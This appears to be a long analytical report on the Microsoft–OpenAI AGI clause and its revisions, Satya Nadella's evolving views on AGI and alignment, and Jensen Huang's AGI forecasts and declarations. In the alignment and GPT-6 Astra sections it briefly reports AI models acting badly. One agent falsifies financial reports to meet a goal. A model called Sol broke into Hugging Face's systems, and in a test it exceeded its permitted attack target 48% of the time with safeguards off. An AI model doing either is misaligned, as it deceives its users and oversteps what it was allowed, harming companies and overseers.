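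Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research was less secure, because it would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. "Research" means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, including models built only for internal use. Microsoft would keep the architecture and weights of other models (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it). The internal models could prove to be the valuable part. If OpenAI built a system that could do most of its AI research and never released it, Microsoft would lose its right to that system just when it had become most useful.

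Verification would also end the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence and the rule that companies had to go through Azure to build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI would also stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.

In return, Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, and it soon set up its own superintelligence team. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models under a limit on computing power, which was well above what the leading models of the time had needed. The announcement ties this limit to AGI "being declared" and does not mention the panel. On that wording, a declaration by OpenAI would have freed Microsoft from the limit even if the panel later rejected the declaration.

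The panel partly answers Nadella's objection to companies that assess their own work. But the companies didn't disclose who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or how the contract defined AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. On a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella had no shared definition or timeline. Independent experts could also disagree if the definition they are given is loose. A psychologist who tests memory and an economist who counts automated jobs could honestly reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

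The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* presents it as ironic that two chief executives who had belittled the term then signed a contract that relied on it. The criticism is fair, but the term had been in the companies' contract since 2019, and removing it would have required them to agree on a replacement. For the time being, they reduced its importance and left the hardest judgement to others.

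Suppose OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year and pays Microsoft 20% of that, or $10 billion. The payments continue after OpenAI declares AGI, so if the panel takes six months to decide, Microsoft collects another $5 billion. If the panel decides that the coding agent isn't AGI, nothing changes. If it verifies the claim, Microsoft loses the $10 billion a year, its access to research and its exclusive rights. Microsoft can still use the agent until 2032, and OpenAI is still committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services.

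Microsoft would also keep its stake in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion at the time. The restructuring had removed the cap on Microsoft's returns from that investment. If news of verified AGI raised the value of the stake by 7.4%, the gain alone would make up for a year of lost payments.

OpenAI had the opposite incentive, since every year without verified AGI would cost it $10 billion in this example. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (Field, 2025) said the deal put OpenAI under a new level of pressure to achieve AGI.

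### 2026: the end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, remained the same. The statement, which Willison quotes in his history of the clause, didn't reveal the definition. A declaration of AGI would still have gone to the expert panel, with the same consequences as in October.

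By then, exclusivity was causing more trouble than the AGI clause. OpenAI had made a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's biggest rival in cloud computing. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

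The companies then revised their agreement on 27 April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to models and products still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

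The announcement did not give the percentage or the cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the deal, puts the percentage at 20. According to GeekWire, The Information reported a cap of $38 billion.

Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and Directions on Microsoft agrees. They are almost certainly right about the payments. Microsoft has also given up exclusivity, so that can no longer depend on AGI either. But the announcement mentions neither the panel nor Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research, which under the October terms would end in 2030 or at verified AGI. It is unclear whether the companies have dropped that condition too.

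Microsoft gave up exclusive rights that it might have lost anyway once AGI arrived, and in return got payments that a declaration of AGI couldn't stop. OpenAI lost its chance to end the payments early, but the agreement capped the total it would have to pay.

Under these terms, OpenAI's Monday declaration changes none of the payments, and nobody needs to decide whether it is true. Claims by Huang and others in September 2026 that AGI had arrived did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft either. If OpenAI pays $10 billion a year and the cap counts only payments made since April 2026, it would reach the $38 billion cap in about three years and ten months, early in 2030. If the coding agent immediately doubled OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft would receive the same $38 billion in half the time.

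The table sets out the result of the same declaration under each version.

| Terms in force | Who decides | What Microsoft loses if the answer is yes | Published or only reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | The right to the new agent and to later technology | OpenAI published the limit to pre-AGI technology, and the trial made the definition public. The board's role comes from press reports. |
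| 2023 | Unclear: a profit test of about $100 billion, perhaps alongside the board's judgement | The same as in 2019, or nothing before 2030 | Only reported, apart from figures that came out at the trial |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | An independent expert panel | Shared revenue, access to research and exclusive rights | The companies published the consequences, but not the definition or the panel's members. |
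| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | No payments; possibly access to research | The companies published the main terms. The 20% share and the $38 billion cap come from press reports. |

### Whether the clause gave Microsoft a motive to belittle AGI

Nadella made his "benchmark hacking" remark less than two months after OpenAI announced its restructuring, when its board could probably still have cut Microsoft off. He knew how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared its largest investment, he worried in an email that OpenAI might become the next Microsoft and leave his company in IBM's position. IBM had put Microsoft's software on its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. At the trial, he described the investment as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire.

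In recorded testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, Wetter put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion, less than the $13 billion it had invested (Quartz, 2026). Nadella told the court that he wanted to protect the investment and fight for it, according to Piedmont Exedra.

His choice of words fits this motive well. He did not just call AGI far away or the word meaningless, but called it nonsense for a company to claim the milestone for itself, which was the power OpenAI's board had over Microsoft. If enough people had come to share this view, OpenAI would have found it harder to declare AGI without looking self-serving, and Microsoft would have had a more sympathetic audience if it sued. The alternative test he suggested at Madrona in March 2025 would have protected Microsoft even better. If AGI required rich countries to be growing at 10% a year, OpenAI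 would have had little hope of reaching it before Microsoft's access ran out in 2030.

Doubts about AGI at Microsoft predate the contract and help explain why the company signed it. Shum doubted OpenAI's progress towards AGI in 2018, more than a year before the clause existed. Nadella was more welcoming in public at first, and echoed Altman's enthusiasm about AGI when the companies announced their partnership in 2019, according to GeekWire. His tone may have changed because the clause had become dangerous. But in 2019 he was also promoting a new deal, and few chief executives would question their partner's goal while doing that.

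Microsoft may also have been safer in February 2025 than the wording of the clause suggests. If the $100 billion test was the only route to AGI, OpenAI could hardly have passed it while expecting to lose money until 2029. And if The Information's source was right that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, Microsoft would have lost little from a declaration of AGI. Microsoft also had the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, and they would have kept what they learned there. Still, Microsoft reportedly fought to remove the clause, which suggests it did not consider the danger negligible.

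Nadella's financial motive doesn't rule out an honest opinion. OpenAI stood to gain billions of dollars by declaring AGI, so he had reason to distrust such a declaration, as did people with no money at stake. The clause gave him an interest in voicing that distrust publicly, and also years of experience with how hard it is to write a definition of AGI that two companies can both accept.

The October 2025 agreement weakened Nadella's motive for belittling AGI claims and gave Microsoft a reason to welcome them. Microsoft could use post-AGI models, and with no limit on its returns it would profit if investors believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The April 2026 agreement removed most of the remaining motive. If the clause had been Nadella's main reason, he should have become noticeably more relaxed about AGI claims after those two dates. If he didn't, that would be evidence against this explanation,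 though Microsoft would still have had other commercial reasons to prefer talking about customers and growth.

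## Nadella's statements on AGI from late 2025 to December 2026

In February 2025 Nadella treated AGI mainly as something companies announce to impress people. By November 2026 he was calling himself "AGI-pilled" and warning that one dominant AI model could destroy the economy and democracy. But he had not said between those dates that AGI had arrived or when it would, so he changed his mind less than the label suggests.

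### "Cognitive amplifier"

Nadella discussed definitions of AGI on 28 October 2025, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an expert panel would verify any declaration that it had been achieved. He was speaking to TBPN, a live technology show, at a conference held by GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers. The hosts also asked how Microsoft's own AI research fitted with its OpenAI partnership. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), he answered that Microsoft had always run competing products on its own infrastructure, such as Linux alongside Windows.

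He went further in November, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him again, joined by Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel asked why Nadella sounded so different from the "AI bro" who says AGI is coming. Nadella said he shared the excitement and that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that it was "still early innings". He borrowed the computer scientist Raj Reddy's idea that AI should be either a "guardian angel" or a "cognitive amplifier". On that view, AI is a tool, and tools have often taken over tasks that only humans could once do.

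Later in the interview, though, Nadella described companies giving an AI agent its own computer and letting it work "fully autonomously". He expected Microsoft to move from selling tools to people to supplying infrastructure to agents, and to charge for each agent as well as each user. He was already planning for more than his amplifier metaphor covers, since an agent that does an analyst's whole job doesn't amplify an analyst.

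Nadella kept economic growth as his measure but was more patient about it. He said the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up in growth, and that he would love to compress 200 years of it into 20, "if we're lucky". At the rate Broadberry estimates for industrialising Britain, output per head would grow to about 2.6 times its starting level in 200 years. Doing that in 20 years would take growth of 4.9% a year, close to the 5% Nadella had mentioned in February.

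Dwarkesh Patel then asked whether he believed the AI labs' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028. Nadella asked what anyone would expect from an independent lab trying to raise money. "They have to put some numbers out there," he said, so that they can pay for computing power. He had similarly explained AGI announcements by what the company stood to gain. But he called the labs' risk-taking a good thing and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Microsoft customers, had performed well so far.

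A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, concludes from the interview that he didn't expect AGI any time soon. That is a fair reading, since he thought "five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" were still needed on the "march towards superintelligence", but the title goes too far. Nadella also said that Microsoft would build a "world-class superintelligence team". When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nadella thought Altman would eventually be right, Nadella neither agreed nor objected.

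In one exchange, Nadella discussed AI that learns on the job. What a human accountant learns stays mostly in that accountant's head, but copies of an AI model could work at thousands of companies and pool what they learned, until the model knew how to do every job and no rival could catch up. Nadella agreed that if one model saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop", but he didn't think this was happening. He said programmers were using several models, as companies use several kinds of database, and he doubted that any one model would win in every industry and country at once.

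### Who gains from AI

In 2026 Nadella talked less about whether AI would become powerful and more about who would benefit. He warned that the industry had to "do something useful" with AI or it would "quickly lose social permission". *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) ran in TechRadar in October, but the remark most likely dates from the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January. He had already used the phrase "social permission" at Madrona in March 2025. At Davos he also told companies that having data and know-how was not enough. Without a new way of producing things, he said, "you really will be stuck" (Fortune, 2026).

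On 14 June he posted a long essay on X, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", which drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. In it he warned of companies everywhere losing value to "a few models that eat everything they see". For example, if an insurer lets an outside model handle its claims for five years and the model's owner can learn from that work, the owner ends up knowing what the insurer knows and can sell that knowledge to competitors. Nadella wrote that there was "no societal permission" for an AI future that "hollows out entire industries". A week later he added that the public would not tolerate companies presenting AI as a way to eliminate jobs, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*.

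The essay also undermines his own growth test. In it, Nadella compares AI to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing ruined industrial communities although "the GDP numbers looked fine on the surface". If that can happen again, growth of 10% a year wouldn't show that AI was going well. Yet he still told CNN in July that AI had to raise GDP or the boom would end badly (Stanciuc 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). The two statements are compatible if growth is necessary but not sufficient, which is a more sensible position than the one he took in 2025.

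Nadella's opinion of public benchmarks hadn't changed. In the essay, he advises companies to run private tests of whether a model improves results that matter to them, "not just external benchmarks". Glenn Lockwood, an engineer commenting on his own website, agrees with this advice but not with the hope that a few AI companies will refrain from taking most of the returns. Lockwood writes that "this is not how capitalism works" and that Nadella knows it.

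Other readers noticed that Nadella's remedy suited Microsoft. He wanted each company to build what he called a "hill climbing machine", a system that keeps learning from the company's staff and data and doesn't depend on any one AI model. Battelle (2026) points out in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* that Microsoft had released seven models of its own under the same slogan shortly before. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella had said that he wanted models Microsoft could license to companies for this purpose. Ojha argues in *Satya's Convenient Truth* that the plan would make Microsoft the "control plane", the layer through which businesses reach and manage AI models.

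In September Nadella complained that the AI industry was "way too self-obsessed" and that ordinary people wanted to see some benefit. Endicott (2026) doubted in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed* that Nadella's executives were listening, because they kept talking about science-fiction futures while Windows users wondered why they needed a chatbot. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, had said earlier in the year that superintelligence was near, according to the episode notes for Nilay Patel's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*.

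### A change of mind about alignment

Nadella's clearest change of mind was about alignment. Asked on the 20VC podcast in October 2026 what he had changed his mind about in the past year, he said he used to assume that models would become aligned on their own as they became more capable. The models had improved as he expected, but the alignment problem remained, and he now thought it might be harder and different in kind, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了* (2026).

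In a post on 10 October, he had already advised companies to treat AI models as insider threats, like a bookkeeper who has legitimate access to the accounts and misuses it. In September he had discussed agents that find forbidden shortcuts to a goal. InternetUA's *Сатья Наделла про майбутнє AI та нову еру Microsoft* (2026) gives the example of a model that is told to improve a company's working capital and falsifies the financial reports to do so. This is the same kind of gaming he had complained about in benchmarks, but here the AI deceives its user.

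On 18 November Nadella told the DealBook Summit in New York that if alignment doesn't happen, "we are in a world of hurt". He also wanted a ban on models whose reasoning people can't read, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella at DealBook*. In February 2025 he had expected the law to be the main constraint on AI, but he now wanted these models banned even if they had done no harm.

Nadella was more immediately worried about cyberattacks. He told DealBook that AI was finding software flaws faster than companies could safely fix them. A bank used to test a critical patch for a week, but attackers now exploit flaws so quickly that the bank has to install the patch immediately, risking an outage. He also said that anyone with an AI model could now carry out what amounts to an attack by a hostile state.

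### What "AGI-pilled" meant

Nadella described himself as "AGI-pilled" in mid-November, talking to reporters after his keynote at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference, in San Francisco. The term means having become convinced that AGI is coming and will change nearly everything. It comes from the red pill in *The Matrix*, which lets the hero see what the world is really like. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes The Verge's report at length.

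Nadella immediately qualified his claim to be "AGI-pilled", saying he was so "in the sense that at an economy level" he was asking how politics and the economy would be organised around AGI. The Verge's reporter had asked for his view of AI after he answered a question about Anthropic's new office software, which competes with Microsoft's. Nadella called this a narrow way to see it and said that a sufficiently capable model "has no limits" and could become a healthcare company or a bank, or take over the government.

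Nadella argued, roughly, that if a model learns from everything it sees, its owner can sell what workers know. Companies would then have no reason to employ those workers, and eventually the model's owner would not need the companies either, leaving one firm with capital and no labour. "It's over, right? For all of us," Nadella said. He told the reporter, "You are also going to somehow be some affiliate of Anthropic."

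This is the same "game set match" scenario that Nadella discussed in November 2025. He agreed then that it would be the end for companies like his, but gave reasons why it wasn't happening. In November 2026 he called it the debate people ought to be having. Both times he said "if", and he didn't claim that any model was close to learning every job, but by 2026 he clearly thought the possibility mattered more.

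Nadella told the reporters that nobody could win a democratic election in an economy with "only capital and there's no labor". He had made much the same argument to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. This prediction is optimistic about voters, who could prevent such an economy only if they acted while their work still gave them some power. Winning the next election also wouldn't help much if a model could take over the government.

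Although Nadella was "AGI-pilled" about what AGI would do to society, he didn't claim that it was already having those effects. He also didn't endorse any company's claim to have reached AGI, although several people, including Huang, had said in September that it had arrived. According to Neely (2026), in *The case for coming second (Semafor)*, he had said in October that AI's effect outside software development had so far been incremental rather than exponential. Asked whether models such as Anthropic's Claude are conscious, he said, "I don't think so." He follows Suleyman in opposing rights for AI models, but said he wasn't dogmatic about it.

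### "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence"

On 6 December Nadella published an essay on LinkedIn, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", which separates building AI from building things with it. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it. Nadella covers the first frontier fairly briefly, writing that people are debating how fast AI should advance because nobody knows well enough how to scale up models and keep them safe. He calls this "the right debate to have" and welcomes the White House's September accord on AI, though Microsoft is not one of the six companies that signed it.

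Most of the essay is about the second frontier, getting a result at the lowest cost. Nadella thinks today's models are capable enough for much everyday office work, so a company should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". He takes the idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return. Someone buying a car gains a lot by asking a second dealer for a price and very little by asking a twentieth.

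Suppose a company uses AI to sort a million customer emails. A small model costs a tenth of a cent per email and gets 3% wrong. A large one costs five cents and gets 1% wrong. If each mistake costs the company a dollar, the total costs are:

- small model: $1,000 + 30,000 mistakes × $1 = $31,000
- large model: $50,000 + 10,000 mistakes × $1 = $60,000

The better model isn't worth its price here. It would be worthwhile if a mistake cost more than $2.45, because it costs 4.9 cents more per email and reduces the chance of a mistake by two percentage points.

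The company can cut its costs further by using both models. One of Nadella's examples is the "decision engine", a small program that chooses among fixed options in milliseconds and can decide when a task needs a large model. If it sends the hardest 10% of emails to the large model, and these include all the ones that only the large model gets right, the costs are $1,000 for the small model, $5,000 for the large one and $10,000 for mistakes, a total of $16,000. But if it sends the wrong emails, the company pays for the large model and still gets most of the mistakes.

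This is good advice for sorting emails, but many tasks are still too hard for any model, as the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's trials showed. For those, a company needs a more capable model before it can consider a cheaper one. Nadella's claim is more plausible for small office tasks than for whole jobs. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, finds the argument strong but also convenient for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

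The essay is hard to reconcile with what Nadella had told reporters three weeks before. If models are mostly interchangeable and a cheap one will often do, no single model is about to absorb the whole economy. Saving a few cents per email would not be the main problem if one model might do that. Nadella could reply that companies that use many models and keep their own data make a monopoly less likely. That approach may work against a lab that is slightly ahead, but not against one whose model is much better than the rest and keeps improving faster.

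### Why his tone changed

The end of the AGI clause at most partly explains the change in Nadella's statements. The October 2025 agreement protected Microsoft's access to models built after AGI, yet in November Nadella was still calling AI a tool and attributing the labs' forecasts to their need for money. In his first major statement after the April 2026 agreement, the June essay, he warned about the leading labs, and he didn't call himself "AGI-pilled" until seven months after the deal. The new terms probably made that remark easier, because while a declaration of AGI could reduce Microsoft's revenue, its lawyers would hardly have wanted its chief executive to sound like a believer in AGI.

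Better AI is a stronger explanation, particularly for his views on safety. He told 20VC that making AI more capable had not made it aligned, and by then he could cite real attacks on software. Agents had also improved enormously on the Remote Labor Index. An AI that could do most of a company's work was a distant possibility in late 2025, but a year later it was reasonable to plan for one. Progress alone doesn't explain why he focused on the danger of a single dominant model, though, since powerful AI could also cause trouble in a market with ten equal competitors.

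Microsoft's business explains that emphasis better, because the company sells access to many models and the tools to manage them, so it does well if no single model dominates. In *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, unhypedai considers Nadella's June warning genuine but points out that Microsoft would be badly hurt if a few labs kept the profits from business AI. Nadella told DealBook that Microsoft could stay slightly behind the most advanced models and use far less computing power. Neely notes that this plan fails if one lab gets far ahead, because Microsoft would then have to bargain with it from a weak position.

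Microsoft's shares in the labs would do little to make up for losing its own business. The company was worth nearly $4 trillion in October 2026. Even if its OpenAI stake grew to ten times its October 2025 value, the stake would replace only about a third of that. Microsoft's main worry in November 2026 was also Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

This interest hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so it can't explain a change of tone by itself, but it could together with better AI. When models could only answer questions, the labs were mostly Microsoft's suppliers and customers. Once models could do office work, the labs began to sell that work themselves, and the possibility Nadella had dismissed in 2025 became a threat to Office. His admission about alignment fits this account less well. He gained little by saying he had been wrong, although Microsoft does sell security software to companies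 that are afraid of their AI agents.

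## Huang's AGI forecasts and declarations, 2023 to 2026

Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled" but never said that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang said several times in 2026 that it had. Two years earlier, he had expected AGI to take about five years, and only by one definition. He changed his definition almost every time he returned to the subject, so what he declared in 2026 was mostly different from what he had forecast.

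### The five-year forecast

Huang usually says that when AGI will arrive depends on what people mean by it. He gave this answer at the New York Times DealBook Summit in November 2023, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot about where AI is* (2026). There he defined AGI as software that could do fairly well, by human standards, on tests of normal intelligence, and he expected it within five years.

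Huang gave a fuller answer at a Stanford economics conference in March 2024, when someone asked how long it would take to create computers that think like humans. He told the audience to imagine giving the computer science industry a list of every test they could think of. "I'm guessing in five years' time, we'll do well on every single one," he said, according to TechCentral. AI could already pass the bar exam but struggled with specialised medical tests such as gastroenterology, which he expected it to pass too.

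Huang gave no date for AI that works like a human mind. He said that scientists still disagree about how to describe the way minds work, and that engineers need a defined goal. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024), an account by SIEPR, the Stanford institute that hosted him, reports that he wasn't sure whether AI would be able to mimic the human mind.

This was a careful answer that gave a forecast people could check, but it favoured the kind of ability that is easiest to build. Exams have a syllabus and a marking scheme, which give engineers a target they don't have for abilities such as getting better at a job over ten years.

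The list matters too, because AI companies that know every test in advance and have five years to prepare can train their models for each one. Suppose the list includes the accountancy exams of fifty countries, and after five years a model passes them all. Then a fifty-first country writes its own tax code and exam. A good accountant could study the code for a few months and pass. The model might pass as well, but its fifty passes wouldn't prove that it could, because it had years of practice on those exams.

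Later that month, at Nvidia's annual conference, Huang asked for an agreed definition of AGI with standardised tests. Maruccia, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence will*, lists the tests Huang suggested: bar exams, logic puzzles, economics tests and exams for future medical students. Huang also suggested a pass mark of "eight percent better than most people".

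That standard is less exact than it sounds, because it depends on who "most people" are. On a medical exam of 100 questions with five possible answers each, someone with no medical training would get about 20 right by guessing, and 8% better than that is about 22. Qualified specialists might average 75, and 8% better than that is 81. A model that scored 60 would easily count as AGI when compared with untrained people, but not when compared with specialists.

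### How the forecast is doing

Within months, gastroenterology was no longer an obvious weakness. In 2023, Suchman, Garg and Trindade tested ChatGPT on self-assessment tests from the American College of Gastroenterology. It scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 62% with GPT-4, below the 70% needed to pass. In 2024, Safavi-Naini and colleagues gave newer models 300 board-style gastroenterology questions. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored about 74%. The two studies used different questions, and 74% is only a narrow pass, but those models are now more than two years old and far weaker than today's.

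A written exam is also only part of how a gastroenterologist qualifies. In the United States, candidates first spend about three years in supervised training, where they learn to examine patients with an endoscope. An AI model can take the exam without that training, so a pass means less for a model than for a doctor. However, Huang forecast only that AI would pass the exam.

On other tests, the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show roughly where AI stood halfway through Huang's five years. Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3 that March because AI found such games hard. Most people would get nothing right on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra's lead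 over them there far exceeds Huang's eight per cent.

But Huang said every test that anyone could imagine. Astra scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer, and it failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. People also take many tests that no chatbot can attempt, such as a violin exam or a plumber's practical assessment.

Huang's forecast is well ahead of schedule if "every test" means written exams. If it also includes practical tests and trial projects, the forecast is still unresolved, with a deadline of March 2029. He also never defined "do well", so there will be some dispute about whether the forecast was right.

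Huang also correctly predicted at Stanford that future systems would work through problems over longer periods instead of answering instantly. Six months later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind. Nvidia worked closely with the labs, so he may have known that something like it was coming.

### "I think we've achieved AGI"

In March 2026, with three years left in his five-year forecast, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. Fridman's site published the exchange in *Transcript for Jensen Huang* on 23 March. Fridman repeated Huang's point that the date depends on the definition, then proposed a definition that he admitted was perhaps "ridiculous". He defined AGI as an AI system that could "essentially do your job" by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. It would have to invent something, find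 customers, sell to them and manage a team of agents and people. Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Fridman asked if an AI system could run a company like that. Huang said it was possible, because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever". He imagined an agent made with OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on its own. The agent might create a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and the business might close soon afterwards. He said plenty of companies like this appeared in the early days of the internet, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could produce.

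At 50 cents each, three billion customers would bring in $1.5 billion. That many customers is a lot to expect for a little app, since more than a billion people use AI but probably not three billion. Huang's comparison with old websites is also weaker than it seems, because building the website was seldom the hard part of starting an internet company. He conceded as much when he added that he couldn't have predicted which of those companies would succeed.

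If nobody can predict success, then luck could produce it. Say that an app made by an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of briefly being worth a billion dollars. If a million agents each launch an app, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Newspapers would then report that an AI had built a billion-dollar company, and Fridman's test would seem to have its winner. But the agent behind it would be no better at business than the 999,999 others. Companies that published only their best Chatbot Arena rating benefited from luck in the same way.

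Huang seems to have understood this difference, because about a minute later he said that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent". Nvidia has lasted more than thirty years and nearly failed along the way, and he doesn't think anyone could build such a company by launching enough apps. But Fridman had asked for an AI that could do Huang's job, which is running Nvidia. By that part of the definition, Huang's answer was that AGI had not arrived.

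Kahn objected that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition, since building a business may not require the full range of human abilities. He also thought Huang knew exactly what headlines he would create, and suggested a stricter standard called "artificial Jensen intelligence". Find a Way called Huang's reasoning "fairly dubious". Both have a point, though Fridman chose the definition and Huang immediately explained how he was reading it. Huang's remarks over the next two minutes showed that he was claiming little.

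Huang's other remarks in the interview make the claim look more modest still. He told Fridman that Nvidia would employ more software engineers in future, because their purpose is to solve problems and writing code is only one of their tasks. His favourite example is radiology. He said that AI became better than people at reading scans in about 2020 and that radiology software everywhere now uses it, yet the number of radiologists has grown because hospitals can process more scans, treat more patients and therefore need more doctors.

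If that is right, an AI can be superhuman at the task people most associate with a job and still not replace the person who does it, which is reassuring for radiologists. But it is a problem for Huang's earlier definition of AGI as passing tests, because scan-reading software passed its test years ago. It also means that his AGI is very different from the one in OpenAI's Charter, which has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Huang thinks companies will keep hiring people to do that work.

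Huang also didn't claim that AI works like a human mind. When Fridman asked about consciousness, he said he expected AI to recognise anxiety and excitement but didn't think his chips would feel them.

### "Kind of senseless"

On 26 August 2026 a stock analyst gave Huang a chance to present AGI as a reason to buy Nvidia's shares. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research noted that OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year and that AI was apparently getting good at improving itself, and he asked how this would affect demand for chips (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

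Huang said demand would grow even faster, because companies would have agents running day and night instead of people typing in questions. He estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using AI directly. Nvidia has about 40,000 employees, and he expected it to have 400,000 or even 4 million agents one day.

He then said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He also said that self-improvement had begun in a rough form, because an agent can write notes after each job on how to do better and read them before the next one. This does improve the agent's work, but it is a long way from an AI designing its successor, which is what most people who worry about self-improvement have in mind.

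AGI "for many tasks" makes little sense if taken literally, because the "general" in AGI means that the system can do nearly all tasks. Nobody calls a pocket calculator AGI for long division, even though it does long division better than any person.

A better argument behind the remark is that AI has overtaken people at different tasks in different years. By Huang's dates, it was reading scans better than radiologists by about 2020. It was passing bar exams by 2024 and solving famous mathematical problems in 2026, and it still can't complete most freelance projects. A date for AGI then depends on which task comes last on the list, such as transcribing music. The choice of that task is fairly arbitrary, and nothing special need happen when an AI learns to do it.

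TechRadar columnist Eric Hal Schwartz reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter, and he may be right*. He thought that how people use today's imperfect AI matters far more than whether it counts as intelligent.

Huang told investors to look at three other things: AI now does useful work, the labs make a profit on the tokens they sell (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and with more computing power they could sell more tokens and make more profit. Nadella also wanted to judge AI by its results, but he looked for gains among the customers, while two of Huang's three points are about the sellers' income. Profitable tokens show that people are paying, but a company might pay for ten thousand AI assistants that its staff hardly use. Huang's third point is also an argument for buying more chips from Nvidia.

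### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Friday 4 September. Two days later, and eleven days after calling AGI milestones senseless, Huang replied on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI's team and mentioned how many Nvidia chips it had used to train the model and how many more were "coming online next". He did not say in the post what he meant by AGI.

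TechSpot reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced the start of the "AGI era". This claim is vaguer than saying that Astra is AGI, since such an era could begin before AGI exists.

OpenAI announced Astra as its most intelligent and aligned model so far. It claimed the best results of any model in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Astra also scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. It took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, roughly half the time its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had needed. OpenAI also said that Astra had helped solve open mathematical problems before its release.

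The claim about alignment came after a Sol model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a serious problem, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

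Astra was clearly a big advance. Whether it was AGI depends on the definition, as Huang used to say. It does extremely well on the kinds of tests he suggested in 2024, but it can't yet do most freelance projects, so it falls well short of the standard in OpenAI's own Charter. Huang congratulated only OpenAI, but TechSpot noted that Astra trailed Claude in some areas, so if Astra was AGI, the Claude models were probably AGI or close to it too.

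TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* complained that Huang had been wrong before and seemed to be selling chips. The first complaint is harder to support than the second, because in March Huang had claimed only that an AI might briefly build a valuable company, which is difficult to disprove.

### Superintelligence that can't cook

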